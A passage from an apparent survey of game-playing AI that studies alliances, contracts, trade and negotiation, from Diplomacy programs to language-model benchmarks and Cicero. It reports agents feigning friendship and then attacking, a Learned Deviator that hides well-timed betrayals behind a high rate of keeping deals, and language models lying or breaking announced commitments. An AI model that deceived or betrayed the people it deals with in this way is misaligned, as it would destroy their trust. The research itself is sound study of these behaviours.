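| DORA | 32 | 13% ± 3 | 50 |

Adjusting for the starting power matters in a tournament of this size. On the scale used to rank players, France's estimated advantage over England was 102 points, more than the 85 points between the first and eighth players.

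Diplodocus clearly played at an expert level, but the margins of error are too wide to show that it was better than the best people, or even better than BRBot. Two people had higher averages, but one had played only one game and the other only two. The contractor who ran the tournament also ended many of the first 80 or so games too early by mistake. The gap between Diplodocus-High and DORA is harder to explain by luck. DORA was a below-average player in games with people, although its self-play method had produced agents that beat top players in the two-player game.

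### Cooperation through moves

Players in no-press Diplomacy can offer an alliance by supporting a neighbour's unit where it stands, even if nobody is threatening it. They can also build a fleet instead of an army, since a fleet may worry a neighbour less. Programs learn these signals from human games, without anyone programming an intention to cooperate. A model trained to imitate human play gives the signals some probability, so the search can select them. Self-play can then teach an agent when they help.

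Bakhtin and colleagues asked three experts to judge games played by the four programs without knowing which was which. All three chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest and the one they would most like to work with. They disagreed about much else. For example, one rated Diplodocus-Low exceptional, and another called it very weak. Each expert saw different games, which may explain some of the disagreement.

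The experts described several ways signals can go wrong. BRBot offered help to almost everybody, so one expert said its offers told other players nothing. DORA made some sensible offers but misjudged how people would respond, and in one game it kept expecting Russia not to attack. Diplodocus-High signalled clearly, but it often tried to win over a player who was attacking it and kept proposing the same alliance after being refused. Diplodocus-Low seemed to reconsider its alliances every turn and sometimes abandoned one before it had brought any benefit.

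*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of researchers' stories about unexpected AI behaviour, includes more detailed recollections from Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped to develop Cicero. He recalls a game in which Diplodocus, playing Italy, moved into one of his home centres in Austria, which is normally an act of war. It then built two fleets and repeatedly supported his units when they didn't need it. He took this as an offer of friendship, began to cooperate and left himself slightly exposed. Diplodocus immediately launched a crippling attack.

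Diplodocus may not have planned its attack on Austria in advance, even though it looks like a carefully planned betrayal. It searches one turn ahead and chooses afresh each time, so it may have supported Austria while that was the best move and attacked when an opening appeared. But its networks could also have learned from self-play that friendly support tends to lead to positions where an attack succeeds. We can't tell which happened from the moves alone. It is also debatable whether a few supporting orders amount to an agreement that a player can break.

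Zijlstra also remembers Diplodocus playing Germany, traditionally a land power, with mostly fleets. This left its western border open to France, but most French players didn't attack because they saw no threat in a fleet. Once, as England, it gave up all its home centres, which left it unable to build new units, but it later recaptured them and finished in a very strong position. Zijlstra has since become more willing to give up home centres for safer territory, though he still finds the full German opening too risky. Dharna and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning favours whatever scores best on average, while experienced people keep a margin of safety. The examples are one player's memories of striking games, so they don't show how often such gambles failed.

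Like SearchBot, Diplodocus takes as input only the current and previous positions and the latest orders. It therefore cannot distinguish a neighbour who has cooperated for five years from one who began last turn if the positions and latest orders are the same. The tournament was also anonymous, so players could not carry a reputation from one game to the next.

All these agents use networks built for Diplomacy. *DipLLM* (2025) instead fine-tunes a large language model (trains it further) to make the strategic decisions. A language model may already have learned some human conventions from its training text, whereas DipNet had to learn them from 150,000 games. But the results from DORA and the human-started agent are a reason to check whether a language model trained for reward still plays in ways people can work with.

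## Contracts and promises between learning agents

The strongest no-press programs learned from human games how to signal an alliance. Agents that learn only from their own rewards often form no alliances, even in tiny games where two of them could easily gain at a third's expense. Researchers have tried to solve this by making the game enforce agreements, or by programming agents to punish players who break them.

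### Alliance dilemmas

Suppose one of three players follows a fixed strategy. The other two then face a two-player game in which each can cooperate with the other or defect. Let *R* be what each gets if both cooperate and *P* what each gets if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets *T* and the cooperator gets *S*. The pair faces a social dilemma if

1. *R* > *P*,
2. *R* > *S*, and
3. *T* > *R* (greed) or *P* > *S* (fear).

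Hughes and colleagues call this an alliance dilemma when it arises between two players inside a larger zero-sum game. The dilemma is strict if 2*R* > *T* + *S* also holds, which means steady cooperation beats taking turns exploiting each other. They generated 1,000 random three-player games with two actions per player and tried 11 fixed strategies for the third player. In 54% of the games, at least one strategy created an alliance dilemma, and 12% of those dilemmas were strict.

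The game of left and right contains a strict social dilemma. If the third player always picks left, the other two can both pick right and get 1/2 each. If they both pick left, all three players get 1/3. If only one of them picks right, it gets nothing and its partner gets 1/2. So *R* = 1/2, *P* = 1/3, *T* = 1/2 and *S* = 0. Neither partner gains by switching to left when the other picks right, but each has reason to fear being the only one to pick right.

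That fear is enough to defeat gradient learning, in which an agent gradually shifts its probabilities towards whatever earns more. If the partner picks right with probability *x*, the agent's average payoffs are

right: *x*/2

left: *x*/2 + (1 − *x*)/3.

Picking left is better unless the partner is certain to pick right. Both learners therefore gradually shift to picking left and get 1/3 each. In the experiment, this happened from every starting point except the alliance.

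Greed does even more damage in Odd One Out, where a player who differs from the other two takes the whole prize. If the third player always picks left, each learner does best by being the only one to pick right. Both end up picking right, so the third player wins everything. By taking turns picking right, the two learners could have averaged 1/2 each.

Hughes and colleagues also tested a longer game, Gifting, as a toy model of economic competition. Three players start with five chips each. On its turn, a player must give one of its own chips to another player or discard it. The player who has received the most chips wins a prize of 1, and players who tie share it. If everyone discards all their chips, each gets 1/3. Two players who swap a chip and discard the rest get 1/2 each, but a player who accepts a chip and gives none back wins the whole prize.

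Three learners trained together soon stopped giving gifts. When one player was replaced by a program that copied another player's gifts, the learner it copied did learn to give, and it shared the prize with the program. Reinforcement learning could teach an agent to benefit from a reliable partner, but it didn't make the learners reliable partners for each other.

### Contracts that the game enforces

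Hughes and colleagues' solution was to add binding contracts:

1. On each turn, every player may submit an offer that names a partner, an action for that partner and an action of its own.
2. If two players submit the same contract, it becomes binding.
3. The program then blocks all their other actions, so both must do what they agreed.

Each agent's network has one output for moves and another for offers, and learns both from the game's rewards. When two agents could sign contracts and the third could not, the two consistently shared the prize and left the third with nothing. When all three could sign, they gave away more chips and discarded fewer, but their rewards fluctuated as they competed to be in the winning pair.

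In a second version, the program no longer blocked any moves, but a player lost 1 point if it failed to do what it had promised within six steps. This penalty was as large as the entire prize, so a player could never gain by breaking a promise.

This version was harder to learn. Untrained agents act at random and break most of their contracts, so they learn never to sign one long before they are able to keep it. To prevent this, training often required agents to offer each other the same randomly chosen contract. They first learned to sign contracts to throw chips away, which they were already doing, and later learned to sign contracts for swaps. By the end of training, two agents usually shared the prize, but they gave less than under binding contracts because they sometimes broke their contracts.

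### Dividing the gains

Allies usually also have to agree on how to divide the reward. Bachrach, Everett and colleagues (2020), in *Negotiating Team Formation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained five agents to negotiate both teams and shares. Each agent has a weight, and a team needs a total weight of at least 15 to earn a fixed reward. A randomly chosen agent proposes a team and a division of the reward. If all the members accept, they receive their shares and the game ends. If any member refuses, the game either continues with a new proposer or ends with no reward for anyone.

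Bachrach and colleagues compared the results with the Shapley value, a standard measure of a fair share. Imagine the players joining a team one at a time. The player who turns it from a losing team into a winning one gets the credit, and its Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders:

φᵢ = (1/*n*!) Σ [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)].

The sum runs over all *n*! orders, *S* is the set of players who joined before player *i*, and *v* is 1 for a winning team and 0 for a losing one. In a parliament where two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2, any two parties form a majority. The second party to join always completes the majority, and each party joins second in a third of the orders, so each party's value is 1/3.

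In one example from the paper, five agents have weights of 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. Any three of them can win together, so an agent's power depends on how many other agents it could win with in a pair.

| Weight | Partners for a winning pair | Share of total weight | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | None | 14% | 7% |
| 6 | 9 | 17% | 15% |
| 7 | 8, 9 | 20% | 23% |
| 8 | 7, 9 | 23% | 23% |
| 9 | 6, 7, 8 | 26% | 32% |

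The trained agents' average rewards were close to their Shapley values, although nobody had programmed them to be fair. When power was very unequal, strong agents got less than their Shapley values and weak agents got more. Telling the agents everybody's Shapley value made no difference, so the likely cause is how they learned to bargain, not ignorance of their own strength.

Bachrach and colleagues also replaced one learner with a hand-written bot. A learner in that position earned about 20% of the reward, compared with 17.8% for a bot that expected a share proportional to its weight and 18.5% for one that used Shapley values. But the bots negotiated poorly, since they rejected an exactly fair offer half the time.

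These agents never have to trust each other, because the game ends as soon as they agree. Agents 7 and 8 can therefore split the reward safely. In an elimination game without enforcement, agent 8 could turn on agent 7 next, so the pair wouldn't be a self-enforcing coalition.

### Deals between Diplomacy agents

Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, added contracts to Diplomacy. They took agents that Anthony and colleagues had trained to play without messages and gave them two ways to make deals for the coming turn.

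In the Mutual Proposal protocol, the only possible deal is peace. Two players at peace may not attack each other's units, enter or occupy each other's supply centres, or help anyone else do so. Each agent simulates the next turn with and without the deal and proposes peace if the deal improves its chance of winning. The deal takes effect if both agents propose it.

In the Propose-Choose protocol, a deal fixes every order that both players will give. Each player may propose one deal to each of the others. It then chooses among all the deals it has made or received, and a deal takes effect only if both sides choose it. An agent therefore has to find a deal that is good for itself and that its partner will prefer to other players' offers.

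The agents look for the deal with the largest product of gains,

(*d*₁ − *d*₁⁰)(*d*₂ − *d*₂⁰),

where *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the two players' chances of winning with the deal, and *d*₁⁰ and *d*₂⁰ are their chances without it. This is the Nash bargaining solution. Suppose, with invented numbers, that France and England each have a 15% chance of winning without a deal.

| Deal | France's chance | England's chance | Product of gains | Product if England could get 18% elsewhere |
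|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | 16% | 0.0010 | England refuses |
| B | 19% | 20% | 0.0020 | 0.0008 |
| C | 17% | 23% | 0.0016 | 0.0010 |

They agree on B, even though A has the largest total. If England could raise its chance to 18% through a deal with Germany, C would become the best choice, so England gets better terms when it has another possible ally. Kramár and colleagues' agents estimate these alternatives by simulating the deals that the other players might make.

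When deals were binding, negotiating agents won up to 2.49 times as often as otherwise identical silent agents under the Propose-Choose protocol, and up to 1.56 times as often under the Mutual Proposal protocol. Their advantage grew with the number of negotiators in the game.

### When agents can break their deals

Diplomacy's rules don't enforce deals, so Kramár and colleagues next added agents that break the deals they make. A Simple Deviator agrees to a deal and then chooses its orders as if it hadn't. A Conditional Deviator assumes that its partner will keep the deal and looks for the orders that best exploit this. For example, if England has promised to move its fleet away from the coast, France can plan to land there. Conditional Deviators won two to three times as often as agents that always kept their word.

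Kramár and colleagues tried two defences. Binary Negotiators refuse all further deals with a player who has broken one with them. This reduced the deviators' advantage, but deviators could still come out ahead when there were few Binary Negotiators. Sanctioning Agents go further and try to harm the deviator for the rest of the game. They choose the orders that maximise

*V*ᵢ − α*V*ⱼ,

where *V*ᵢ is their own chance of winning, *V*ⱼ is the deviator's, and α is 1. When Sanctioning Agents outnumbered the deviators, the deviators won much less often than they did.

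Kramár and colleagues also built a cleverer traitor, the Learned Deviator, which keeps every deal until the immediate gain from breaking one is large enough and the other players' ability to retaliate is small enough. They tuned these two thresholds by playing the agent against six Sanctioning Agents. The best version won 1.7% more often than its opponents under Mutual Proposal and 1.0% more often under Propose-Choose. If every game had a winner, the larger figure would mean winning about 14.5% of games, compared with 14.25% for each opponent, so punishment had removed almost all the advantage of betrayal.

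The Learned Deviator kept 99.8% of its deals under Mutual Proposal and 99.7% under Propose-Choose. In the Mutual Proposal games where it broke a deal, it waited until turn 82 on average, and those games lasted an average of 101 turns. It won about 53% of them. Betrayal may not have caused all those wins, since the agent broke deals only when it was already in a good position. Still, its record shows how a high follow-through rate can hide well-timed betrayals.

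Punishing a traitor also lowers the punisher's own chance of winning. Suppose Germany can choose between a plan that gives it and a traitor a 20% chance of winning each, and one that gives Germany 18% and the traitor 10%. If Germany is a Sanctioning Agent, it chooses the second, because 18 − 10 is more than 20 − 20. Germany gives up 2 percentage points to take 10 from the traitor, and the other five players gain all 12. Every player except the traitor therefore benefits when somebody else punishes the traitor, but each would rather not do it themselves.

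Kramár and colleagues programmed their agents to punish cheating and didn't train the networks any further, so the agents couldn't learn to stop. The researchers found that a population of these Sanctioning Agents is only close to an equilibrium, so agents that kept learning might stop punishing or start to cheat. The experiments therefore show that credible punishment can make honesty profitable, but not that self-interested agents will learn to punish. Hughes and colleagues also supplied the enforcement in their games.

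Elimination makes the problem worse because a Sanctioning Agent retaliates only against players that break deals with it. A traitor that cripples its victim therefore faces little retaliation. These agents also negotiate only through formal deals that cover a single turn, whereas Cicero makes promises in ordinary language.

### Contracts among language models

Language models can read the terms of a contract without special training, which makes it easier to compare ways of supporting cooperation. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several, first in theory and then in tests. One of their games is a prisoner's dilemma in which two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets nothing, so each player does better by defecting whatever the other does.

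A contract can change this. Suppose a player who defects must pay the other 2 points. Against a cooperator, defecting now earns 3 − 2 = 1, while cooperating earns 2. Against a defector, who also has to pay, cooperating earns 2 and defecting earns 1. Cooperating earns more in both cases, so both players should cooperate.

Repetition can work without a contract if each player threatens to defect forever after a betrayal. If the game continues after each round with probability δ, cooperation pays as long as

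2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ),

which means δ ≥ 1/2. The left side is the total from cooperating throughout, and the right side is one successful betrayal followed by mutual defection. In a game with eliminations, δ also depends on whether the victim survives to retaliate.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that if every player prefers some outcome to an equilibrium of the game, contracts can support that outcome in equilibrium, and so can a mediator that chooses moves for the players who delegate to it. Repetition and sufficiently detailed reputations can do the same if the game is likely enough to continue. But universal defection remains an equilibrium, so the theorem doesn't predict which equilibrium players will reach. In a constant-sum game like Diplomacy, it could apply only to an alliance of some of the seven players.

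Tewolde and colleagues told six models to maximise their own points in four social dilemmas. Under the contract and mediator mechanisms, the models proposed and voted on the terms. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows results for a simulated population in which the more successful models gradually replace the others.

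| Mechanism | Average payoff | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, including partners' earlier partners | 0.23 | – |
| Reputation, partners' own records only | 0.32 | – |
| Repetition with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

All the mechanisms can support full cooperation in theory, but their results differed greatly in practice. Changing partners was especially harmful. The gains under contracts were also uneven. A version of Gemini 3 Flash averaged 1.14, more than full cooperation would have yielded, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes too nice.

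The near-total defection without a mechanism may not be typical of language models. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports that in prisoner's dilemmas, every model it tested either cooperated far more than people do or didn't cooperate at all. A high rate of cooperation isn't always a sign of good judgement. In the group game in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), no model entirely stopped contributing, even when its partners' behaviour made every contribution a loss.

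Playing repeatedly doesn't reliably make models keep their word either. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi and colleagues had the models play each game for ten rounds. In a game of contributing to a shared pot, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 broke at least 97% of their announcements in the first round, but about 10% or fewer by the last. Llama-4-Maverick continued to break more than 80%. In the volunteering game, the share GPT-5.2 broke rose from 10% to more than 30%. More honesty doesn't necessarily mean more cooperation, since a player can truthfully announce that it will contribute nothing.

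An agent that keeps promises must know who can release it from them. If France has promised England support, England can release France from the promise, but Germany can't. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) reports that larger models dropped a promise when anyone told them to, while smaller models kept a promise even after the party they made it to had released them. In a game of alliances, a rival could exploit the larger models by telling them that their promise no longer counts.

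Strict rules for making offers can prevent some errors, but they don't guarantee sound bargaining. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) tested two models in an auction where bidding one's true value is always the best strategy. One model did so in all 30 trials. The other did so in only one, though its bids were usually close to the true value. With a fixed format for offers, both models always reached agreement in two-party bargaining. A three-party task of dividing goods succeeded only 4.2% of the time, so the study provides little evidence about bargaining in larger groups.

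### Do their coalitions hold together?

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, studied how language models sort themselves into teams to answer questions. They call a division into teams Nash-stable if no single agent would rather move to another team or work alone. They prove that a stable division exists under certain conditions, one of which is that agents can reliably tell better teams from worse ones. The models they tested didn't meet this condition. Their margin of error was between 0.14 and 0.22, and the guarantee requires it to be below 0.04.

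A second theorem gives a minimum probability of stability, based on how consistently agents answer when asked the same question again. Guo and colleagues calculate a minimum of about 35% for their main experiment, although one number in the calculation comes from the experiment itself.

The experiment used six agents, two each from GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3. When Guo and colleagues simply asked the agents which team they preferred, 41.8% of trials ended in a stable division. General step-by-step reasoning raised this to 58.4%, and a prompt that led the agents through each team's skills and costs raised it to 73.2%.

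These figures show that the prompt made the agents' answers more consistent, but not that the agents chose good teams. Guo and colleagues value a team by its combined skills minus a penalty for coordination, and divide that value equally among its members. By their published formula and skill scores, the first GPT-4 agent gets about 0.57 alone and less than 0.20 in any team. Roughly the same is true of the other five, so the only stable division should be all six working alone. The figures also call for caution because *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) gives the same rates of 73.2% and 58.4% for tests with 4, 8 and 16 agents, not six.

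The experiment also assumes that agents report their preferences truthfully, and it tests stability only against moves by one agent at a time. Alliances often break up because several players leave together. Suppose any two of three players can win a prize of 1 by forming an alliance. If all three share it equally, two of them can leave and take 1/2 each. If two already have 1/2 each, the third can offer one of them 0.6 to switch sides. Whatever the division, some pair can do better. The core of a game is the set of divisions that no group can improve on by leaving, so the core of this game is empty. *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* (2026) leaves open whether its model of coalitions among AI agents has a non-empty core.

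## Trading goods and favours

An immediate swap of goods doesn't need anybody to enforce it, unlike a contract about future moves. Favours are riskier, because a player who supports an ally's attack in Diplomacy, sends troops to a neighbour in Cooperate to Compete or gives away a chip in So Long Sucker may get nothing in return. In a race to win, even a safe swap has a drawback, because whatever a player hands over makes a rival stronger.

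### Helping a rival

Catan players collect building materials and spend them on roads, settlements and cities, and the first to reach 10 points wins. A settlement is worth one point and costs one brick, one wood, one wool and one wheat. Suppose White is ahead, Red lacks only wool for a settlement, and Blue has one wool but needs brick. The table gives invented chances of winning.

| | Red | Blue | White |
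|---|---|---|---|
| No trade | 30% | 25% | 45% |
| Blue gives Red the wool for one brick | 45% | 30% | 25% |
| Blue gives White the wool for two bricks | 24% | 36% | 40% |

The swap with Red helps both traders at White's expense and puts Red in the lead. Red gains three times as much as Blue, but Blue should still prefer the swap to no trade because it raises Blue's own chance of winning from 25% to 30%.

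Blue can do better by offering the wool to White. White would prefer no trade, but it loses much less by giving Blue two bricks for the wool than by letting Red have it. Blue could break a promise not to sell to Red, but once White holds Blue's only wool, Blue has none left to sell.

A race to win is constant-sum, so when only two players remain, no swap can help both. A swap can also be a mistake with three players. If Red already had nine points, the wool would immediately win it the game, so Blue should refuse to trade however many bricks Red offered.

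### Learning to trade

Cuayáhuitl, Keizer and Lemon (2015), in *Strategic Dialogue Management via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to trade in four-player Catan while an existing program made all the other decisions. The network's input was 160 numbers describing the agent's cards, the board, the buildings and roads, and the turn. The network chose among 73 actions: 70 offers of one or two cards for another card, and three replies (accept, reject or counter).

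The reward depended on the agent's own points. If the agent had just gained points, it received the full gain for a reply or a tenth of the gain for an offer. Otherwise it received a tenth of its total. An agent with six points therefore received 0.6 for an offer that gained nothing but only 0.1 for an offer that gained one point, although a higher total did raise its later rewards.

The trained agent won 53% of 10,000 games against three copies of the existing program, where an equal share would be 25%. An agent that learned its offers from 32 games between people won 27%. The trained agent made about as many offers per game as the existing program did in the same seat, but completed 343 trades compared with the program's 282, mainly because it accepted more offers.

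This shows that trading more can help, but the agent had no way to learn which opponents to avoid trading with. Its input used the same code for all three opponents' buildings and left out their points and cards, so the agent couldn't tell the leader from the player in last place. The published list of inputs also omits the terms of the offer the agent is answering.

Bonjour, Haliem and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Making in Monopoly using a Hybrid Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach*, trained agents for four-player Monopoly. The agents receive 240 numbers as input, covering each player's position and cash and the ownership and development of 28 properties. Of the 2,922 possible actions, 2,772 are trade offers. An offer to buy or sell specifies one of three rivals, one property and one of three prices, so there are 3 × 28 × 3 = 252 offers of each kind. An offer to exchange two properties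 specifies a rival and both properties, so there are 3 × 28 × 27 = 2,268 of these.

During the game, an agent's reward is its net worth divided by the combined net worth of the rivals still playing, so enriching a rival lowers the agent's reward. Among the agents that learned every decision, the best won 70% of its games against three hand-written programs.

A hybrid agent won 92%. It used fixed rules for two decisions, whether to buy a property it landed on and whether to accept a trade. It accepted any trade that gave it another monopoly, a complete colour group on which the owner can build. Otherwise it accepted if

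(*p*ₒ + *c*ₒ) − (*p*ᵣ + *c*ᵣ) > 0,

where *p*ₒ and *c*ₒ are the price of the property and the cash that it would receive, and *p*ᵣ and *c*ᵣ are what it would give. The rule ignores what the trade does for the other player. A rival who needed a $200 property to complete a colour group could buy it from this agent for $201.

The agent may have got away with this because its opponents were just as generous. The hand-written programs deliberately offered properties they had little use for but that could give the other player a monopoly. Bonjour and colleagues also introduced the two fixed rules together, so the results don't show how much the trading rule contributed.

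In *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Johanson, Hughes and colleagues (2022) tested whether agents could discover trade for themselves. In their game, Fruit Market, half the players are good at growing apples but get more reward from eating bananas, while the other half are good at growing bananas but get more reward from eating apples. Each agent sees a 15-by-15 patch of the map, along with information such as what it holds and the current offers. It can move, harvest, eat or offer to exchange a chosen number of apples and bananas. Sixteen agents learned separately, playing in games of ten, for an average of 800 million steps.

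The agents at first grew both fruits for themselves, then learned to specialise and trade. Prices largely followed supply and demand, and some agents became merchants who bought fruit where it was cheap and sold it where it was expensive.

Trade depended on the game carrying out both halves of a swap at once. *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recounts how agents that could only drop fruit and pick it up learned not to give any away. An agent that drops an apple can't be sure another agent will leave a banana in return. Fruit Market also has no winner, so an apple grower doesn't lose just because its trading partner does well.

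### Language models among several competitors

*Agents of Change* (2025) also uses Catan, with four language-model agents that have increasing freedom to revise themselves. The simplest reads a plain description of the game and chooses a move. The next also receives a structured account of the position, a list of available actions and some basic strategy. The paper aims to improve long-term planning in general, including negotiation.

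Trading matters more in *SidConArena* (Feng, Chen and He, 2026), which adapts the board game Sidereal Confluence. Players negotiate in ordinary language, make binding trades, turn raw materials into more valuable goods, and bid for permanent assets. Trade can increase total value because players start with goods that others can use better.

The models usually made valid moves but often bargained poorly. In one game, an agent held a scarce token that several others wanted but accepted the first reasonable offer without asking anyone else to bid. In the Catan example, Blue would make the same mistake if it sold its wool to Red without first asking White.

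Feng and colleagues also found models paying more than the listed value for ships, the currency used in auctions. GPT-4o-mini gave three units of industry, worth 3 in total, for one ship, worth 1. This could be rational, since one more ship may decide an auction. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often either problem occurs.

*Cattle Trade* (Müller and Müller, 2026) uses a card game in which four players compete to collect sets of four matching animals. A player's score is the total value of its complete sets multiplied by the number of sets, so the same animals can be worth very different amounts to different players. Four chickens are worth 10 points to a player with no other set. If a player already has four horses, worth 1,000 points, adding the chickens raises its score to (1,000 + 10) × 2 = 2,020. Selling that player its last chicken for a few coins is therefore a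 serious mistake.

On its turn, a player may auction a new card, then either sell it to the highest bidder or keep it by paying that bidder the amount they bid. The auctioneer may profit from a high bid or use a low one to keep the card cheaply.

A player may instead challenge a rival who owns the same kind of animal:

1. The challenger puts money cards face down, and may include cards worth nothing.
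2. The rival sees how many cards there are but not their value. It can take them and give up its animal, or make a hidden counteroffer.
3. After a counteroffer, the players exchange the money, and whoever offered more wins the contested animal or animals.

Offering a rival worthless cards succeeds only if the rival accepts them unseen. The offer deceives without a false statement or a broken promise. Unlike in an ordinary trade, the rival can't simply decline.

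Müller and Müller ran 242 games with seven language models and three hand-written programs. In the 98 games used for the main ranking, Gemini 3 Flash won 73% of those it played. A program that tracked cards and estimated its rivals' money won 54% and ranked above the other six models. It never accepted a hidden offer, whereas the lowest-ranked model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, accepted 51% of those it received. That model once challenged a rival when it had no money.

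Frequent bluffing didn't guarantee success. Gemini 3 Flash offered only worthless cards in 9% of its offers, compared with 26% for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and 27% for the card-tracking program. Gemini 3 Flash seemed to judge better when to bluff, doing so against rivals with no money and making large offers to rich ones.

One program had a rule against keeping an auctioned card when the payment would help a leading rival. It was the weakest of the three programs, but it also limited its own spending, so its poor results don't show that the rule was bad. The models couldn't talk to each other, and all seven were inexpensive and set to low reasoning effort, so the results provide little evidence about alliances or about the strongest models of 2026.

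In *TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026), six simulated countries negotiate tariffs and shares of each other's markets once a year for five years. The program enforces every valid agreement that two countries sign. A deal with one supplier automatically reduces the other suppliers' shares in proportion, and they have no say in it. Suppose a country buys 50% of its cobalt from A, 30% from B and 20% from C, and then promises C 40%. A and B then split the remaining 60% in their old ratio of 5 to 3, which leaves A with 37.5% and B with 22.5%.

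A signed deal may still deliver less than expected, because an exporter with too many orders has to ration its goods. Kong and colleagues therefore score each country on growth, inflation, unemployment, trade balance and how far it met its supply targets. They tested five agents, with each type controlling three countries against another type:

| Agent | Proposals accepted | Final score |
|---|---|---|
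| Random choices | 15% | 38.4 |
| Fixed rules | 35% | 46.9 |
| Language model told to reason step by step | 75% | 57.1 |
| The same, with memory of the current game | 80% | 60.2 |
| TACTIC, which also plans and models its partners | 85% | 68.8 |

Kong and colleagues conclude that the rate of agreement is a poor guide to the value of the deals. Their results only partly support this, since both columns rank the five agents in the same order. But the last two rows show that a small difference in agreement can accompany a large difference in value.

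TACTIC records what it receives from each deal and lowers its estimate of a partner's reliability if the partner delivers less than agreed, however friendly the partner sounded. Over 20 successive games, its score rose from 58.2 to 73.2, while a version that kept nothing between games rose from 58.4 to 65.2. Since that version couldn't learn from earlier games, the later games may have been easier. The final gap of 8 points is therefore a better estimate of the benefit of experience than the full rise of 15. All the language-model agents used GPT-4o-mini, so the benefit may differ for a stronger model.

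### Bargaining between two

Language models have done better in two-party bargaining. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) compared them with trained business students in exercises from a negotiation course. In a job negotiation over several issues, pairs of students achieved 87% of the largest possible joint gain on average, and pairs of GPT-5 agents achieved 96%. Some models also lied often, with reported lie rates of about 40% for Gemini 3 Pro, 34% for GPT-5.2 and 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rates for xAI's models were much lower.

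In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), language models played 9,840 negotiations between a buyer who knew the likely demand for a product and a seller who didn't. The models reached agreement 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the possible gain before counting the cost of delay. They took about three rounds on average, against a theoretical benchmark of 1.25, and the delay cost 21% to 34% of the possible gain. The weakest models accepted a contract that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with at most 0.6% for the stronger ones.

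These results don't show that the models would trade well in Catan. In a two-party negotiation, a negotiator can usually treat its alternative to a deal as fixed and ignore its partner's profit, provided its own terms are good. In a game with three or more competitors, a negotiator's alternative depends on what the others will offer, and its partner's profit may cause it to lose.

### When a trader can go bankrupt

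Monopoly is the only one of these trading games that eliminates players. In Cattle Trade, a player who twice bids more than it has is excluded only from that auction. The reward that Bonjour and colleagues used shows how an elimination can change the value of a trade.

Suppose an agent has a net worth *w* and its active rivals have *W* between them. A trade that adds *a* to the agent's net worth and *b* to its partner's improves the reward if

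(*w* + *a*)/(*W* + *b*) > *w*/*W*, or equivalently *a*/*b* > *w*/*W*.

Let every active player be worth $2,000, and suppose a trade would add $100 to the agent's net worth and $250 to its partner's.

| Rivals still playing | Reward before the trade | Reward after the trade |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.336 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.494 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.933 |

The trade is worth making with three rivals, but not after one of them goes bankrupt. With only one rival left, the two players' rewards are reciprocals (*w*/*W* and *W*/*w*), so no trade can raise both.

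An agent that learned from this reward would have reason to become choosier as players dropped out. Bonjour and colleagues report how often their agents won but not how the agents' trading changed after a bankruptcy. Their most successful agent couldn't become choosier about the offers it accepted, because it applied the same rule however many rivals remained.

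## Cicero, an agent that negotiates with people

The trading agents in the last section mostly made formal offers, and the game carried out any deal they reached. In full-press Diplomacy, players negotiate in ordinary language and nobody enforces their agreements. In 2022 Meta introduced Cicero, the first AI agent to play this form of the game at a human level. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes Cicero's two main parts, a language model that writes the messages and a planner that chooses the moves. The planner is like the one in Diplodocus, the no-press program.

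Both parts learned from games on the website webDiplomacy. The moves came from about 125,000 games, and about 40,000 of these also contained messages, 12.9 million in all. A language model trained only to imitate these messages would sound like an average player, but its messages would have little to do with any good plan. Most of Cicero's design is meant to connect its messages to its moves.

### From the board to a message

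In one example from the paper, Cicero is playing France and is at war with England, though both would do better if they stopped. England has a fleet in the English Channel. France has a fleet within reach of Edinburgh and armies in Kiel and Holland. Cicero offers a truce that would free England to fight Russia and France to fight Italy. It arrives at a message like this, and deals with the reply, in six steps:

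1. Predict every player's moves from the board and the conversations.
2. Improve the predictions by planning.
3. Choose a move for itself and one for the person it is writing to.
4. Write several messages that fit those two moves.
5. Reject the bad messages and send one of the others.
6. Start again after every message it sends or receives.

The first predictions come from a network that imitates people. On its own, this network is easily misled by false messages. In one position, it gave a 94% probability to England shipping an army to Norway. Russia then thanked England for agreeing to send the army to Belgium, although England had not agreed to this, and the network raised the probability of Belgium to 85%. People usually thank each other for real agreements, so the network had learned to treat thanks as evidence of an agreement.

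Cicero corrects such mistakes by planning with piKL, the human-regularised search described earlier, which accounts for both what each player would gain from a move and how likely a person would be to make it. Because conversations are private, Cicero plans separately for each opponent and uses only the messages the two have exchanged. If it has arranged with Germany to attack England, it shouldn't predict that England will defend against a plan England hasn't heard about.

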